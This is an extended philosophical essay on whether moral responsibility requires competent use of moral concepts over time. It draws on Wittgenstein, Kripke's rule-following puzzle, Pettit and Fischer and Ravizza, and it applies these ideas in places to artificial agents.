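# Whether moral responsibility requires sustained competent use of moral concepts over time

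## What is the claim that responsibility needs sustained use of moral concepts?

An agent is morally responsible if others can fittingly praise or blame it for what it does. Ordinary adults are morally responsible in this sense, while infants and non-human animals, on the usual view, are not. One possible explanation is that adults grasp moral concepts, such as wrong, promise, betrayal and fairness, and infants do not. The sustained-use requirement is a demanding version of this idea, on which an agent is morally responsible only if it uses moral concepts appropriately across a series of judgements or exchanges, and not just in a single judgement.

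The word "responsible" has other uses that are not relevant here. A parent's responsibility for a child is an obligation, and a gust of wind is responsible for a broken window only in the sense of causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being a responsible agent in general from being responsible for a particular act. Someone who steps on a stranger's foot by accident has an excuse for that act, but others may still blame them for other things. A two-year-old who does the same needs no excuse, since nobody could reasonably demand better. In the philosopher Gary Watson's terms, the child is exempt, and the sustained-use requirement is a claim about who is exempt.

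### Three senses of responsibility

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility is one thing. Watson argued in 1996 that it has two faces, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own values, and so reveals what Watson calls the agent's "fundamental evaluative orientation". Accountability also involves other people, who demand certain conduct of the agent and resent or reproach the agent if it falls short. David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for a third sense, answerability, which applies when others can ask the agent for its reasons for acting.

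Shoemaker illustrates the last two senses with a marriage. Every year George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, despite her hints, and she ends up disappointed in him. In another version, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says that Martha holds George answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply with the same main title, objects that George bears the same kind of responsibility in both versions and that his failure is just more serious in one of them. On Smith's view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. People are not responsible for their height or heartbeat, because being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it.

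The dispute affects what the sustained-use requirement could cover. If Smith is right, there is only one kind of responsibility, and the requirement applies to all of it or none. If Watson and Shoemaker are right, the requirement can apply to accountability without applying to attributability, and it is most plausible for accountability. A boy's contempt for a classmate can be his own, and ugly, whether or not he could explain what is wrong with it. But holding him to account means addressing a moral demand to him, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson argues that such a demand presumes that the person receiving it can understand it. Blame is partly a moral message, so it loses its purpose when its target cannot understand it. R. Jay Wallace similarly argues that it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if they are at least a candidate for exchanging moral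 criticism and justification.

Attributionists, including Smith, think that if an act is attributable to an agent in the right way, that is enough for others to hold the agent accountable for it, even if they could not expect the agent to recognise that the act was wrong. On this view, responsibility does not require sustained use of moral concepts, however long the series of uses is supposed to be.

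### Knowing right from wrong

Outside that camp, the idea that a responsible agent must know right from wrong is almost commonplace. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Agent*, a short teaching text, defines a moral agent as a person who can discern right from wrong and whom others can hold accountable. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, draws on a survey by Kenneth Himma to set out what he calls the standard account, whose two main conditions are free choice and knowledge of the difference between right and wrong. He notes that philosophers often take the knowledge condition to mean "knowing how to apply moral concepts and principles". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats free will as a capacity for intentional agency, choice and control that is not specifically moral, but holds that moral responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes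 "the capacity for moral cognition".

This condition is easily confused with the weaker one that an agent be able to consider the consequences of an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility share three conditions: the agent contributed causally to the outcome, could consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. None of these is stated in terms of moral concepts. A four-year-old may know that repeating what her brother whispered to her will make him cry, and so meet the condition about consequences. But she may lack the thought that telling would be a betrayal, or any sense that his tears count against telling in a way that a scolding from her mother does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists the belief that one is doing a certain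 thing separately from the belief that the thing is wrong. It allows that the capacity to form such beliefs might matter, rather than the beliefs themselves.

### Having a moral concept

On a widespread view, having a concept is just knowing how to apply it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, relies on a rough version of this view, on which an agent has a concept if it is "able to appropriately and accurately use the concept". Semler observes that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they do not yet have moral concepts. Semler suggests that the required ability includes telling moral norms, such as the norm against hitting, from merely conventional ones, such as the norm against wearing pyjamas to school. It may also include the ability to recombine concepts, which philosophers call generality. An agent that can think that Anna's lie was wrong and that Ben's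 gift was generous should also be able to think that a lie of Ben's would be wrong.

Barbara Herman made a related point in a Stanford lecture, printed in the Tanner Lectures, that compares moral literacy with musical literacy. A person who has memorised the titles and dates of famous operas, but can't tell by listening whether Mozart or Verdi wrote a piece, is not musically literate. Literacy in a domain means being able to use what one knows, and the skill can develop further. By the same standard, a person who could recite a definition of betrayal but never recognised a case of it would not understand the concept well.

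The view that concepts are abilities has serious opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) contrasts it with the default position in cognitive science, that concepts are mental representations, something like words in an inner language. Defenders of that position object that the ability view explains little about mental processes and does not easily account for how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), grants that the use-based view has been mainstream in English-language philosophy for decades, but rejects it. He holds that having the concept of a thing is being able to think about such things as such, and that sorting them correctly or drawing the right inferences about them is not part of having the concept. The disagreement matters here because the sustained-use requirement gets much of its appeal from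 the premise that concepts are for using, and on Fodor's view a person could have the concept of betrayal and apply it badly.

Even if the use-based view is correct, it concerns what an agent is able to do, and an ability can go unused. A sleeping translator still knows Portuguese. Semler likewise distinguishes having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it on some occasion. Both matter when people blame someone for a particular act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to a first approximation, they credit the person with certain powers and see the behaviour as arising from the person's having and exercising them. This requires the person to exercise those powers in the act itself, but not obviously on a series of occasions.

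### The requirement and its three readings

No author appears to defend the sustained-use requirement in those terms. It is a reconstruction from arguments about what it takes to have a concept, respond to reasons and take part in a moral conversation. Several recent works make similar claims.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) come closest to this claim in *Artificial Persons*, which asks whether an AI system could be a person in the sense used by the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, persons have two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call these powers "essentially diachronic", meaning that a person exercises them over time (in Rawls's phrase, "over a complete life"). They allow that a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might have feelings, but they doubt that it could be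 a person and are unsure whether "momentary personhood" makes sense at all. However, their claim is about personhood, the status of a being that can make claims of justice on others, and someone could accept it while holding that a short-lived agent can still deserve blame.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". A responsible agent must be able to endorse its actions, revise them and answer for them. For example, someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise having kept or broken it. But this account may not require a history, because Keshet's own example of an act that expresses a commitment is a single deliberate deception, which does not depend on any later act. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* likewise ties the accountability of AI systems to the strength of their commitments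 to norms, and measures that strength by how far a system keeps up its performance as its internal constraints change. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) includes the ability to "sustain engagement over time" among its criteria for moral consideration, which concerns how others should treat a being, not whether they may blame it.

The requirement can mean three different things. On the constitutive reading, an actual record of competent use is part of what makes an agent responsible. On the capacity reading, responsibility needs a standing ability to use moral concepts competently on many occasions, whether or not those occasions arise. On the evidential reading, a long record of competent use is needed only so that others can know that the agent is responsible.

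An extreme case shows how they differ. Suppose an agent comes into existence fully formed, reads a confidential letter, tells its contents to the one person the writer wanted to hide them from, and is destroyed a minute later. Is it to blame for a betrayal?

On the constitutive reading, an agent with no record of competently using moral concepts is not to blame for an act, however well it understood what it was doing. Oddly, a second agent with the same abilities and the same thoughts when it acted might be to blame merely because it had a longer history. The reading also needs an account of when the record must exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent is responsible for an act either because it meets the conditions when it acts or because it met them at some suitable earlier time. If later exchanges could complete the record, an agent might become blameworthy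 for an act through conversations it had a week afterward. If only earlier exchanges count, no agent can be blamed for its earliest acts.

On the capacity reading, the agent may well be to blame. That depends on whether it had the ability when it told the secret, so its destruction a minute later makes no difference. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This comparison is open to dispute. *The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* accepts that responsible agents are those with a capacity to understand moral reasons and be moved by them, but argues that modelling this capacity on the dispositions of objects runs into a "fatal normative objection". The verdict can be defended without the comparison, however. Smith calls agents answerable "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to demand a justification, and she adds that the agent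 need not even remember its reasons. The demand only has to make sense, and it would make sense to ask the letter-reader why it told the secret, even though it is no longer there to reply.

The evidential reading leaves open whether the agent is responsible and holds only that observers cannot tell. One disclosure is too little to show whether the agent understood confidences or was producing words at random, so those who come across the case afterwards should suspend judgement. This has some merit as a description of ordinary practice. Coeckelbergh points out that when people doubt whether someone is a responsible agent, they go by how the person appears to them in interaction, because they cannot inspect the person's mind. He concludes that appearance is a good enough basis for ascribing a "virtual" responsibility. The evidential reading is more cautious, because it allows that an agent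 could be responsible even if nobody could find out.

Strictly, then, the evidential reading is not a condition on responsibility. It fits easily with the capacity reading, since the ability to use moral concepts makes the agent responsible and a record of using them shows others that the agent has that ability. Only the constitutive reading adds a new claim. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the common view about right and wrong, whose defenders nearly always discuss what an agent can do and rarely what it has done.

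### Length in time and breadth across cases

The phrase "across a series" is also ambiguous. A series may be long, with many actual exchanges over time, or broad, covering many possible situations, including ones that never arise. A broad series could include what the agent would judge if the secret were trivial, if the colleague had agreed to its release, or if keeping it put a child in danger. An agent can have breadth at a single moment, just as a person can know now how she would vote under a dozen circumstances.

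Much of the philosophical material supports a requirement of breadth of competence across cases, though it seems to support one of a long record. George Bealer analyses concept possession in terms of "a certain kind of reliable pattern in one's intuitions", which depends on which cases the intuitions cover, not how long they take. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility rests on responsiveness to reasons, ask for a pattern that is partly "hypothetical". In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a study of AI agents, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) call a policy coherent when its verdicts stay the same as long as the morally relevant features do, and change when those features change in a way that matters. They warn that without such coherence, a sample of good verdicts may not represent how the system will behave elsewhere.

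Competence over a long period does not guarantee competence across a wide range of cases, or vice versa. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar interpret Rawls as worrying that citizens who obey just laws only while it suits them are fragile in their compliance. Such a citizen may have a spotless record for forty years and would still defect once the balance of power shifted. An agent might also judge a wide range of cases sensibly on Monday and be unable to do so by Thursday. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accordingly list consistency across varied inputs and coherence over long periods as separate things to check when testing AI systems.

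An adviser, who could be a person or a machine, judges that passing on a colleague's secret would be a betrayal, and keeps it. Ten exchanges later, the adviser passes on another colleague's secret and calls this honesty. The circumstances are the same: the second colleague spoke in the same confidence, has as much to lose, and has not given permission, and the adviser has no new reason to tell. This raises the question of whether the first judgement showed a competent grasp of betrayal.

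That depends partly on what the adviser would have said about the second secret if someone had described it during the first exchange. If the adviser would have called disclosing it honest, the fault was a failure of breadth and was there from the start. Its use of "betrayal" depended on something incidental, perhaps the wording of the request, and the ten exchanges only revealed this. If it would have called both disclosures betrayals, its grasp of the concept may have been good during the first exchange, and the fault arose later.

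Even then, we cannot tell from the two verdicts alone what went wrong. The adviser may have lost the concept, or it may have changed its mind for a reason it could state, in which case it owes a retraction of what it said before. Or it may have known that it was betraying a confidence and chosen a more flattering word. If the second judgement shows that the adviser never understood betrayal, that tends to exempt it from blame for the second disclosure. But if the adviser did understand, the disclosure was a betrayal despite what the adviser called it, and the adviser can fairly be blamed. A requirement so strict that it treated every such misuse as proof of incompetence would therefore excuse hypocrites as well as the confused.

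## Can one correct judgement show that an agent has a moral concept?

The adviser's first verdict, that passing on the colleague's secret would be a betrayal, was correct. But an agent can give a correct verdict without understanding it. A small child may have noticed that adults nod when she calls hitting "wrong", and may know nothing more about the word. A longer series of correct judgements may not settle whether an agent has the concept either. The best-known arguments on this point are about rules and words in general, so they need some adapting before they apply to moral concepts.

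### Following a rule only once

In section 199 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein says that it cannot be that just one person followed a rule, and did so just once. He calls following a rule, giving an order and playing chess "customs (uses, institutions)". This bears on concepts because using a word with understanding is like following a rule. Someone who understands "green" applies it to green things and withholds it from others. Wittgenstein's German word for a custom here is *Gepflogenheit*. According to Morelli's *Wittgenstein on Habit and Custom* (2024), it is one of four expressions that translators have rendered as either "custom" or "habit". The difference matters in English because one person can have a habit alone, while a custom usually belongs to a group.

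Interpreters of Wittgenstein divide in much the same way. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, argues that rules exist only where a community largely agrees in how it acts on them. His opponents, G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, think Wittgenstein means recurrent rather than joint activity, so that someone who had always lived alone could follow a rule by acting in a regular way. Malcolm accepts that following a rule requires many occasions but thinks regularity is not enough. He cites Wittgenstein's example of a thrush, which repeats the same phrase in its song without giving itself a rule and following it. Wittgenstein also asks how often people must apply a rule before anyone can speak of a rule. He gives no answer, and Malcolm thinks there isn't one.

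Neither reading implies that every rule-follower needs a long record. On Malcolm's reading, a hiker who follows a signpost only once in her life can still be following a rule, because she has had some training and other people regularly use signposts. The many occasions of use can be mostly theirs. Baker and Hacker's reading puts more weight on what the individual does, at least if she is alone. But they say that mastery of a technique "is manifest in its exercise on a multiplicity of occasions", which describes how mastery shows itself and leaves open whether someone could have it before showing it.

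Appealing to a practice may not explain what makes a use correct. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, points out that people can take part in a practice incorrectly, for example by crossing themselves the wrong way as they enter a church. If a second practice, of assessing how people cross themselves, is supposed to determine the right way, people can get that one wrong too, and so on without end. McCullagh notes that Wittgenstein says following a rule *is* a practice, not that it rests on one.

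### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned these remarks into a puzzle about addition. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Kripke writes as ⊕ and defines as follows:

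x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5, but she has never added numbers that large. All her past answers would have been correct whichever function she meant.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. He wants to know what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that he is not asking how she can know what she meant. He allows her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought. She might say that she learned a general rule for adding any two numbers. But the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too, suggesting that by "any two numbers" she meant any two numbers below 57.

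Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that the difficulty would arise even if she had done the sum before, and cites a footnote in which Kripke says as much. Guardo defines a function called "grus", which gave the ordinary sum in the past but now always gives 5. A person who has answered 125 to the same question a hundred times would be wrong to give that answer today if she means grus. Guardo also imagines a community that has already answered every possible addition problem. Its complete record would still fit both plus and grus.

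### A moral version

Kripke's example is arithmetical, but he took the puzzle to apply to all meaningful language. A moral version is easy to construct. Suppose that Clara has judged two hundred acts, including lies, thefts and broken promises, and has called them wrong exactly when they were. None of the acts affected more than a thousand people. Now define a concept, "quong", in this way:

An act that affects a thousand people or fewer is quong if it is wrong.

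An act that affects more than a thousand people is quong if it is not wrong.

Clara then hears about a company that hid a dangerous fault from five thousand customers. This was wrong but not quong. If she calls it "wrong", the sceptic can ask what in her first two hundred verdicts makes this the right way to go on, since each of them would also have been correct if she had meant quong. Quong can also be defined like grue, so that an act is quong if it is wrong and takes place before midnight tonight, or if it takes place later and is not wrong. The sceptic can then raise the same question tomorrow even about a case exactly like one Clara judged yesterday.

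For any finite list of cases that an agent has judged, and any case not on the list, there is a concept that agrees with "wrong" about everything on the list but disagrees about the extra case. Judging the extra case can rule out that rival concept, but another can be constructed in the same way. If ten cases remain, and the verdict in each is either "wrong" or "not wrong", there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to complete the list, and only one of them matches "wrong" throughout. Each new judgement halves the number of possible completions, but the number of possible cases is unlimited, so no finite number of judgements rules out every rival.

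If one judgement doesn't determine which concept Clara has because it fits several concepts, then a longer series doesn't either, because two hundred or even two million judgements would also fit several concepts.

Still, an observer can learn a great deal from a series of judgements. Even Kripke's sceptic agrees that his hypothesis is "wild" and no doubt false, and only asks what makes it false. Someone who wants to know whether a child understands "wrong" can ignore quong and consider more likely rivals. When the child says that hitting is wrong, she may mean that it makes people cry, that her teacher forbids it, or that it gets her into trouble. A question about a lie that nobody discovers, or about a cruel order from the teacher, would help to separate these meanings from the concept of wrong, while a hundred more questions about hitting in the playground might not. How informative a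 series is depends much more on how well its cases separate the likely alternatives than on its length.

### What the agent would have said

One natural answer to the sceptic is the dispositional view, which holds that what a person means by a word depends on how she is disposed to use it, including in cases that never come up. Clara had never considered a fraud on five thousand people, but if someone had asked her about one last year, she would have called it wrong. Similarly, the woman in Kripke's example would have answered 125.

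Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that a person would die of old age before she heard the whole question, so she is not disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers like these. Similarly, a moral case could involve too many parties and details for anyone to understand, and a version of quong could differ from "wrong" only in such a case.

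Kripke also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition by "plus", which is why her answers are wrong. If her dispositions determined what she meant, whatever she was disposed to say would be right. The objection is, if anything, stronger in moral cases. Suppose Clara tends to excuse her friends. On the simplest dispositional view, her word "wrong" would mean "wrong, unless a friend of mine did it", and she would be using it correctly. It is more natural to say that she has the concept of wrong and applies it unfairly.

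In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman thinks that these objections succeed only against views that match each word with a few particular dispositions. On his view, what a person means depends on what best fits the whole of her use, past and potential, so any one disposition can be mistaken. For example, a man who calls a distant raccoon a cat in poor light is mistaken, because he would call it a raccoon if he came closer, and he believes that cats don't turn into raccoons when people approach them. By the same reasoning, Clara's excuses for her friends are mistakes if they conflict with more settled dispositions, such as her insistence that whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on who did it.

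Jackman answers the objection about finite dispositions by arguing that people are disposed to do more than complete whole calculations. Asked to add 1 to an enormous number that ends in 7, a person will change the 7 to an 8 and ignore the digits before it. She doesn't check how large the number is, which counts against the idea that she means a function that changes above a certain size. Similarly, Clara doesn't check whether a fraud affects more than a thousand people before deciding whether wrongness still counts against it. Her indifference to the number is a fact about her now, and a reason to think she means wrong rather than quong.

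Guardo would not accept this answer. He argues that to rule out grus, a person would need to be disposed now to answer 125 on, say, her fiftieth birthday, and he doubts that anyone has dispositions tied to dates. If someone does, the sceptic can ask what makes the disposition about that birthday and not some other day. One could try extending Jackman's point, since people don't look at a calendar before they add. But whether or not that works, Guardo's objection does not support relying on a record instead. A record contains only some of the answers that a person was disposed to give, and Guardo's argument starts from the premise that even a complete record fails.

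### Agreement with other people

Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein comes closest to requiring a series of uses. His Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means plus, and asks instead when other people may say that she does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say so if they observe, in enough cases, that her use agrees with theirs. On this account, a single case would not normally justify saying that she means plus.

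This view could support two of the readings of the sustained-use requirement. It resembles the evidential reading because it concerns when others are entitled to credit a speaker with a concept. But evidence is normally evidence of some further fact, and on this view there is no further fact about the speaker for her record of use to be evidence of. A defender of the constitutive reading could therefore say that having a concept could only consist in having a good enough record.

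Making a person's grasp of a moral concept depend on agreement with her community gives the wrong result for moral reformers. An early opponent of slavery disagreed with most of the people around her about what was wrong, and it would be perverse to conclude that she had a weaker grasp of the concept than they did. A defender could reply that she agreed with them about theft and murder, and that this was agreement enough. But then agreement shows that she and they are talking about the same thing, not who is right about slavery. Appealing to the group doesn't solve the original puzzle either, because a whole community's record of judgements would fit quong as well as Clara's does. Wright (1984) holds that, as far as objective meaning is concerned, the community fares no better in the end than a single speaker.

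### Two tests of breadth

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed more practical criteria for having a concept. One is Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which requires an agent to be able to recombine its concepts. If a person can think that one thing has a property, she must also be able to think the same of the other things she has an idea of, and to think that the first thing has other properties she understands.

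The number of thoughts this requires grows quickly. An agent with ideas of five people and four moral properties, such as being honest or cruel, should be able to combine them into twenty thoughts. If it understands that Anna betrayed Ben, it should also be able to consider whether Ben betrayed Anna, or whether it has itself betrayed them both. An agent that could apply "betrayal" to other people's conduct but could not understand a question about its own would not meet the constraint. But the constraint only requires the ability to think these thoughts, so an agent can meet it in full at a single moment without ever having thought most of them.

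The generality constraint is also fairly weak. It requires only that the agent be able to form thoughts, not that they be true. It would not even exclude quong, since an agent with that concept could think that Anna's lie was quong and that Ben's was too.

The other test, which comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, is whether the agent can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Semler treats this ability as a minimum for having moral concepts. Earlier theorists, including Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, had proposed that young children go through a stage of confusing morality with convention, but Turiel disputed this, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*. In the task that he and his followers developed, a child hears about someone who breaks a rule, then says how serious it was, whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, and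 whether it would be all right in another school or country. A child who understands the difference will typically say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong.

A single answer would reveal little, because a child who condemns both hitting and wearing pyjamas might only be reporting what her school forbids. The contrast between her answers is informative, but a researcher can collect them all in a few minutes. Like the generality constraint, the task requires the agent to handle different cases, but not to have a history of doing so.

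Researchers disagree about how well the task identifies moral understanding. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, note that it has been used to study children and clinical populations. Harmful acts had seemed to produce a "signature pattern" of answers, in which people judge the acts to be serious and wrong everywhere, whatever an authority says. But most of that evidence came from simple playground offences, and when Kelly and colleagues asked about a wider range of harmful acts, the pattern did not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* surveys evidence on whether the pattern also fails in other cultures. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, goes further and doubts that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement.

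These criticisms make it risky to use the task as a test of whether someone has a moral concept. An adult who thinks that an authority can sometimes make a harmful punishment permissible may understand the concept of wrong and hold a considered view about authority. The idea behind the task is more secure, since an agent that thought every moral rule would lapse as soon as someone in charge cancelled it would seem to be missing something about wrongness.

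### How a creature could come to follow rules

Neither test explains how an agent could aim to get a concept right rather than merely react in a regular way. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* (2023), Pettit tries to explain this by imagining how "humanoids", who are like human beings except that they do not yet follow rules, would come to follow them. He focuses on basic rules, which people follow without a definition, as when they judge that something is a game or a tool.

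The humanoids begin with what Pettit calls sensitisation. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors for food, whatever their colour or size, and a simple robot could do the same. The humanoids can similarly learn to respond to certain plants and animals. But the pigeon attends only to particular doors and has no thoughts about triangularity, so it can't try to apply the idea of a triangle correctly.

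This changes when the humanoids start to hunt together. Each has to know what kind of animal the others want to catch, so they begin to think about the kind as well as the animal in front of them. They also begin to use signs, and Pettit imagines that they call one kind of animal a "tigroo". But they are still not following a rule. If two hunters disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they may just give up the hunt. Each uses the word as he is inclined to, and nothing in their practice so far gives him reason to think his inclination could be mistaken.

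Pettit thinks that teaching and learning supply what is missing. A teacher and a learner assume that there is one pattern for both of them to recognise, and that each can generally recognise it. When they disagree, they can no longer dismiss it as a difference in how they use a word. They have to suppose that at least one of them is wrong, perhaps because he was standing too far away or has poor eyesight. At first they may settle the matter by finding out what most others think, but later they learn to recognise the sources of error directly. They now have a standard that each can try to meet but may fail to meet, and for Pettit this makes them rule-followers.

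Pettit says that the humanoids defer to others to track the property, not for the sake of agreement, and that a whole generation can be mistaken. So majority agreement does not make something a tigroo. This is important if the account is to cover moral concepts, though Pettit's examples here are mostly things like colours and games. A person who thinks a disclosure was a betrayal, and hears a friend call it honest, might ask whether one of them has missed a fact or has something to gain from the answer. Treating the disagreement as a difference in taste would suggest that she was not trying to get anything right.

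In Pettit's account, disagreement with other people shows each humanoid that its own responses can be wrong. Time also matters, because the humanoids have to learn the ability. In a note, Pettit allows that a solitary humanoid could conceivably notice that its responses vary over time, identify what was interfering with them, and try to correct for it. He thinks this unlikely, but it suggests that one's own earlier judgement could serve much the same purpose as another person's.

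It doesn't follow that an agent must go on exchanging judgements to keep the ability. Pettit says that the humanoids' assumptions about a shared pattern may just be dispositions to act as if those assumptions were true. He also allows that people can follow rules out of habit, as long as they are ready to stop and think when something seems wrong. He compares them to a cowboy who strolls behind his cattle, singing, and would step in if one strayed. The cowboy controls the herd even if none ever does. Similarly, a person who would reconsider her verdict if a friend challenged it can be using the concept properly even if nobody challenges it.

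### Having a concept at a moment

If what matters is how an agent would respond, it seems that the agent could have a concept at a single moment. Colin McGinn defends a view of this kind, which Malcolm quotes and rejects. McGinn holds that "which concepts a person possesses depends simply on facts about him", and thinks God could have made one person who followed rules even if nobody else ever existed. On Fodor's view, having a concept is being able to think about a thing as such, which also requires no history.

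Wittgenstein's remarks raise a serious difficulty for one version of this view. People sometimes say they grasped a word's meaning in a flash. If they mean that an image, a feeling or a formula came to mind, that experience can't be what having the concept consists in, because it could accompany quong as easily as wrong. Clara might feel vivid disgust as she judged the fraud, but the feeling would not determine what she ought to say about the next case.

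But a state that someone is in at a given moment need not be something passing through her mind then. A firm can be solvent at midnight on 31 December because it has the means to pay its debts, even if it pays none of them that night. Similarly, Clara could have the concept of wrong at midnight because of how she would judge a range of cases and respond to objections, rather than because of what she was thinking at the time.

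Malcolm's main objection is that someone who had always been alone could not distinguish between following a rule and thinking she was following one, so whatever seemed right to her would be right. Jackman's account offers a partial reply, since it allows one of her dispositions to conflict with the rest. Malcolm would probably say that this is only a conflict between two of her own inclinations, neither of which has authority over the other. This dispute is unresolved, but it is about whether a concept requires a community. If Malcolm is right, a person's concepts depend partly on her training and on what other people do, but it doesn't follow that she must have a long record of using them herself.

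McGinn, in discussing Kripke, also distinguishes meaning something at one time from meaning the same thing at two times. Finding out whether the adviser meant the same thing by "betrayal" in both conversations requires comparing them. But the adviser could have meant something definite in the first conversation even if it later changed how it used the word. Meaning something at one time therefore doesn't require meaning the same thing later, and someone who wants to make sameness of meaning over time a condition of responsibility needs a reason other than that a word must mean something.

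### Which reading the arguments support

These arguments favour the capacity reading of the requirement. The generality constraint, the test of whether an agent distinguishes moral from conventional rules, and Pettit's account all require an ability that would show in many different cases, but they do not require the agent to have met those cases already. Kripke's puzzle leaves it uncertain whether any set of dispositions could fully determine what a person means, but it casts at least as much doubt on whether a record of past use could.

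The arguments also support the evidential reading. An agent could misunderstand the concept in many ordinary ways and still make one correct judgement, but a varied series of correct judgements can rule out most of these misunderstandings. So a single correct judgement does not show that the agent has the concept, although the agent may well have it and be using it competently in that judgement.

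The constitutive reading has less support, and the best of it comes from the idea that following a rule requires actual regularity, or that having a concept is just agreeing with others in enough cases. Someone could accept either idea, but would then have to explain why the regularity must be in this agent's own past, and how a person can judge correctly that something is wrong when most of her community is mistaken about it.

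It is harder to say how wide the capacity must be. Clara may be fair about money but blind to the ways she humiliates her younger brother, and it would be odd to conclude from this that she lacks the concept of wrong. If the capacity had to cover every case, almost no one would have the concept. On Jackman's view, her blindness counts as a mistake as long as it conflicts with the rest of what she thinks and would say about wrongness. She can therefore have the concept of wrong while failing badly to see that it applies to how she treats her brother.

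## Does being guided by moral reasons take a pattern of responses?

Someone can have the concept of wrong and still not act on it. Clara might see that a joke would humiliate her brother, judge that making it would be wrong, and make it anyway because her friends are listening. Many philosophers therefore tie responsibility to reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and to act on them. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop the best-known version, on which a responsible agent must recognise reasons in a regular pattern. This sounds much like a requirement of sustained use of moral concepts.

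### The mechanism behind an act

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Someone has regulative control over an act if she could have done something else instead. She has guidance control if she guides what she actually does in the right way, whether or not she had an alternative. They think that responsibility requires only guidance control, and support this with a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous. Suppose Clara is about to tell her friends a secret. A rival wants the secret to come out, and is ready to take over her brain if she shows any sign of keeping quiet. She never does, and tells the secret because she enjoys gossip, so the rival doesn't intervene. Clara could not have kept the secret, but she seems as much to blame as if the rival had never existed.

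Because of the rival, it is difficult to explain Clara's control by asking how she would have responded to other reasons. If the person whose secret it was had begged her to keep quiet, the rival would have made her tell it anyway. So Fischer and Ravizza ask about the mechanism that produced the act rather than about the whole agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mechanism is the narrower set of the agent's features that actually caused the act, which in this case is Clara's ordinary deliberation. We can leave the rival out and ask what that deliberation would have led to if someone had begged her to keep quiet.

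Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, write that an agent has guidance control of an act if and only if the act issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Most of the theory's content lies in what "moderately" and "own" mean.

### A killer with one strange reason

A strongly responsive mechanism would lead the agent to do otherwise whenever there was sufficient reason to. This is too strict a requirement for responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* points out that people who knowingly do wrong would fail it just by doing wrong, and would therefore escape blame. A weakly responsive mechanism needs only one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises that reason, and does otherwise because of it.

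Fischer and Ravizza show that weak responsiveness is not enough with the case of a killer who would stop for only one bizarre reason. Suppose, for example, that he would stop to avoid missing the weather forecast, but not because his victims pleaded with him, the police arrived, or going on would cost him his own life. He counts as weakly responsive because there is a possible situation in which he has a reason to stop and stops for it, but he hardly seems to be in touch with reasons at all. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* presents the same difficulty with a shoplifter and notes that Fischer and Ravizza call it the "problem of strange patterns".

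The killer's one response is suspicious because it is unconnected to anything else he would do. Someone who understood why missing a forecast counts against an activity would also understand why a death counts against it even more. A single response therefore doesn't show whether he is responding to a reason or merely has an odd trigger.

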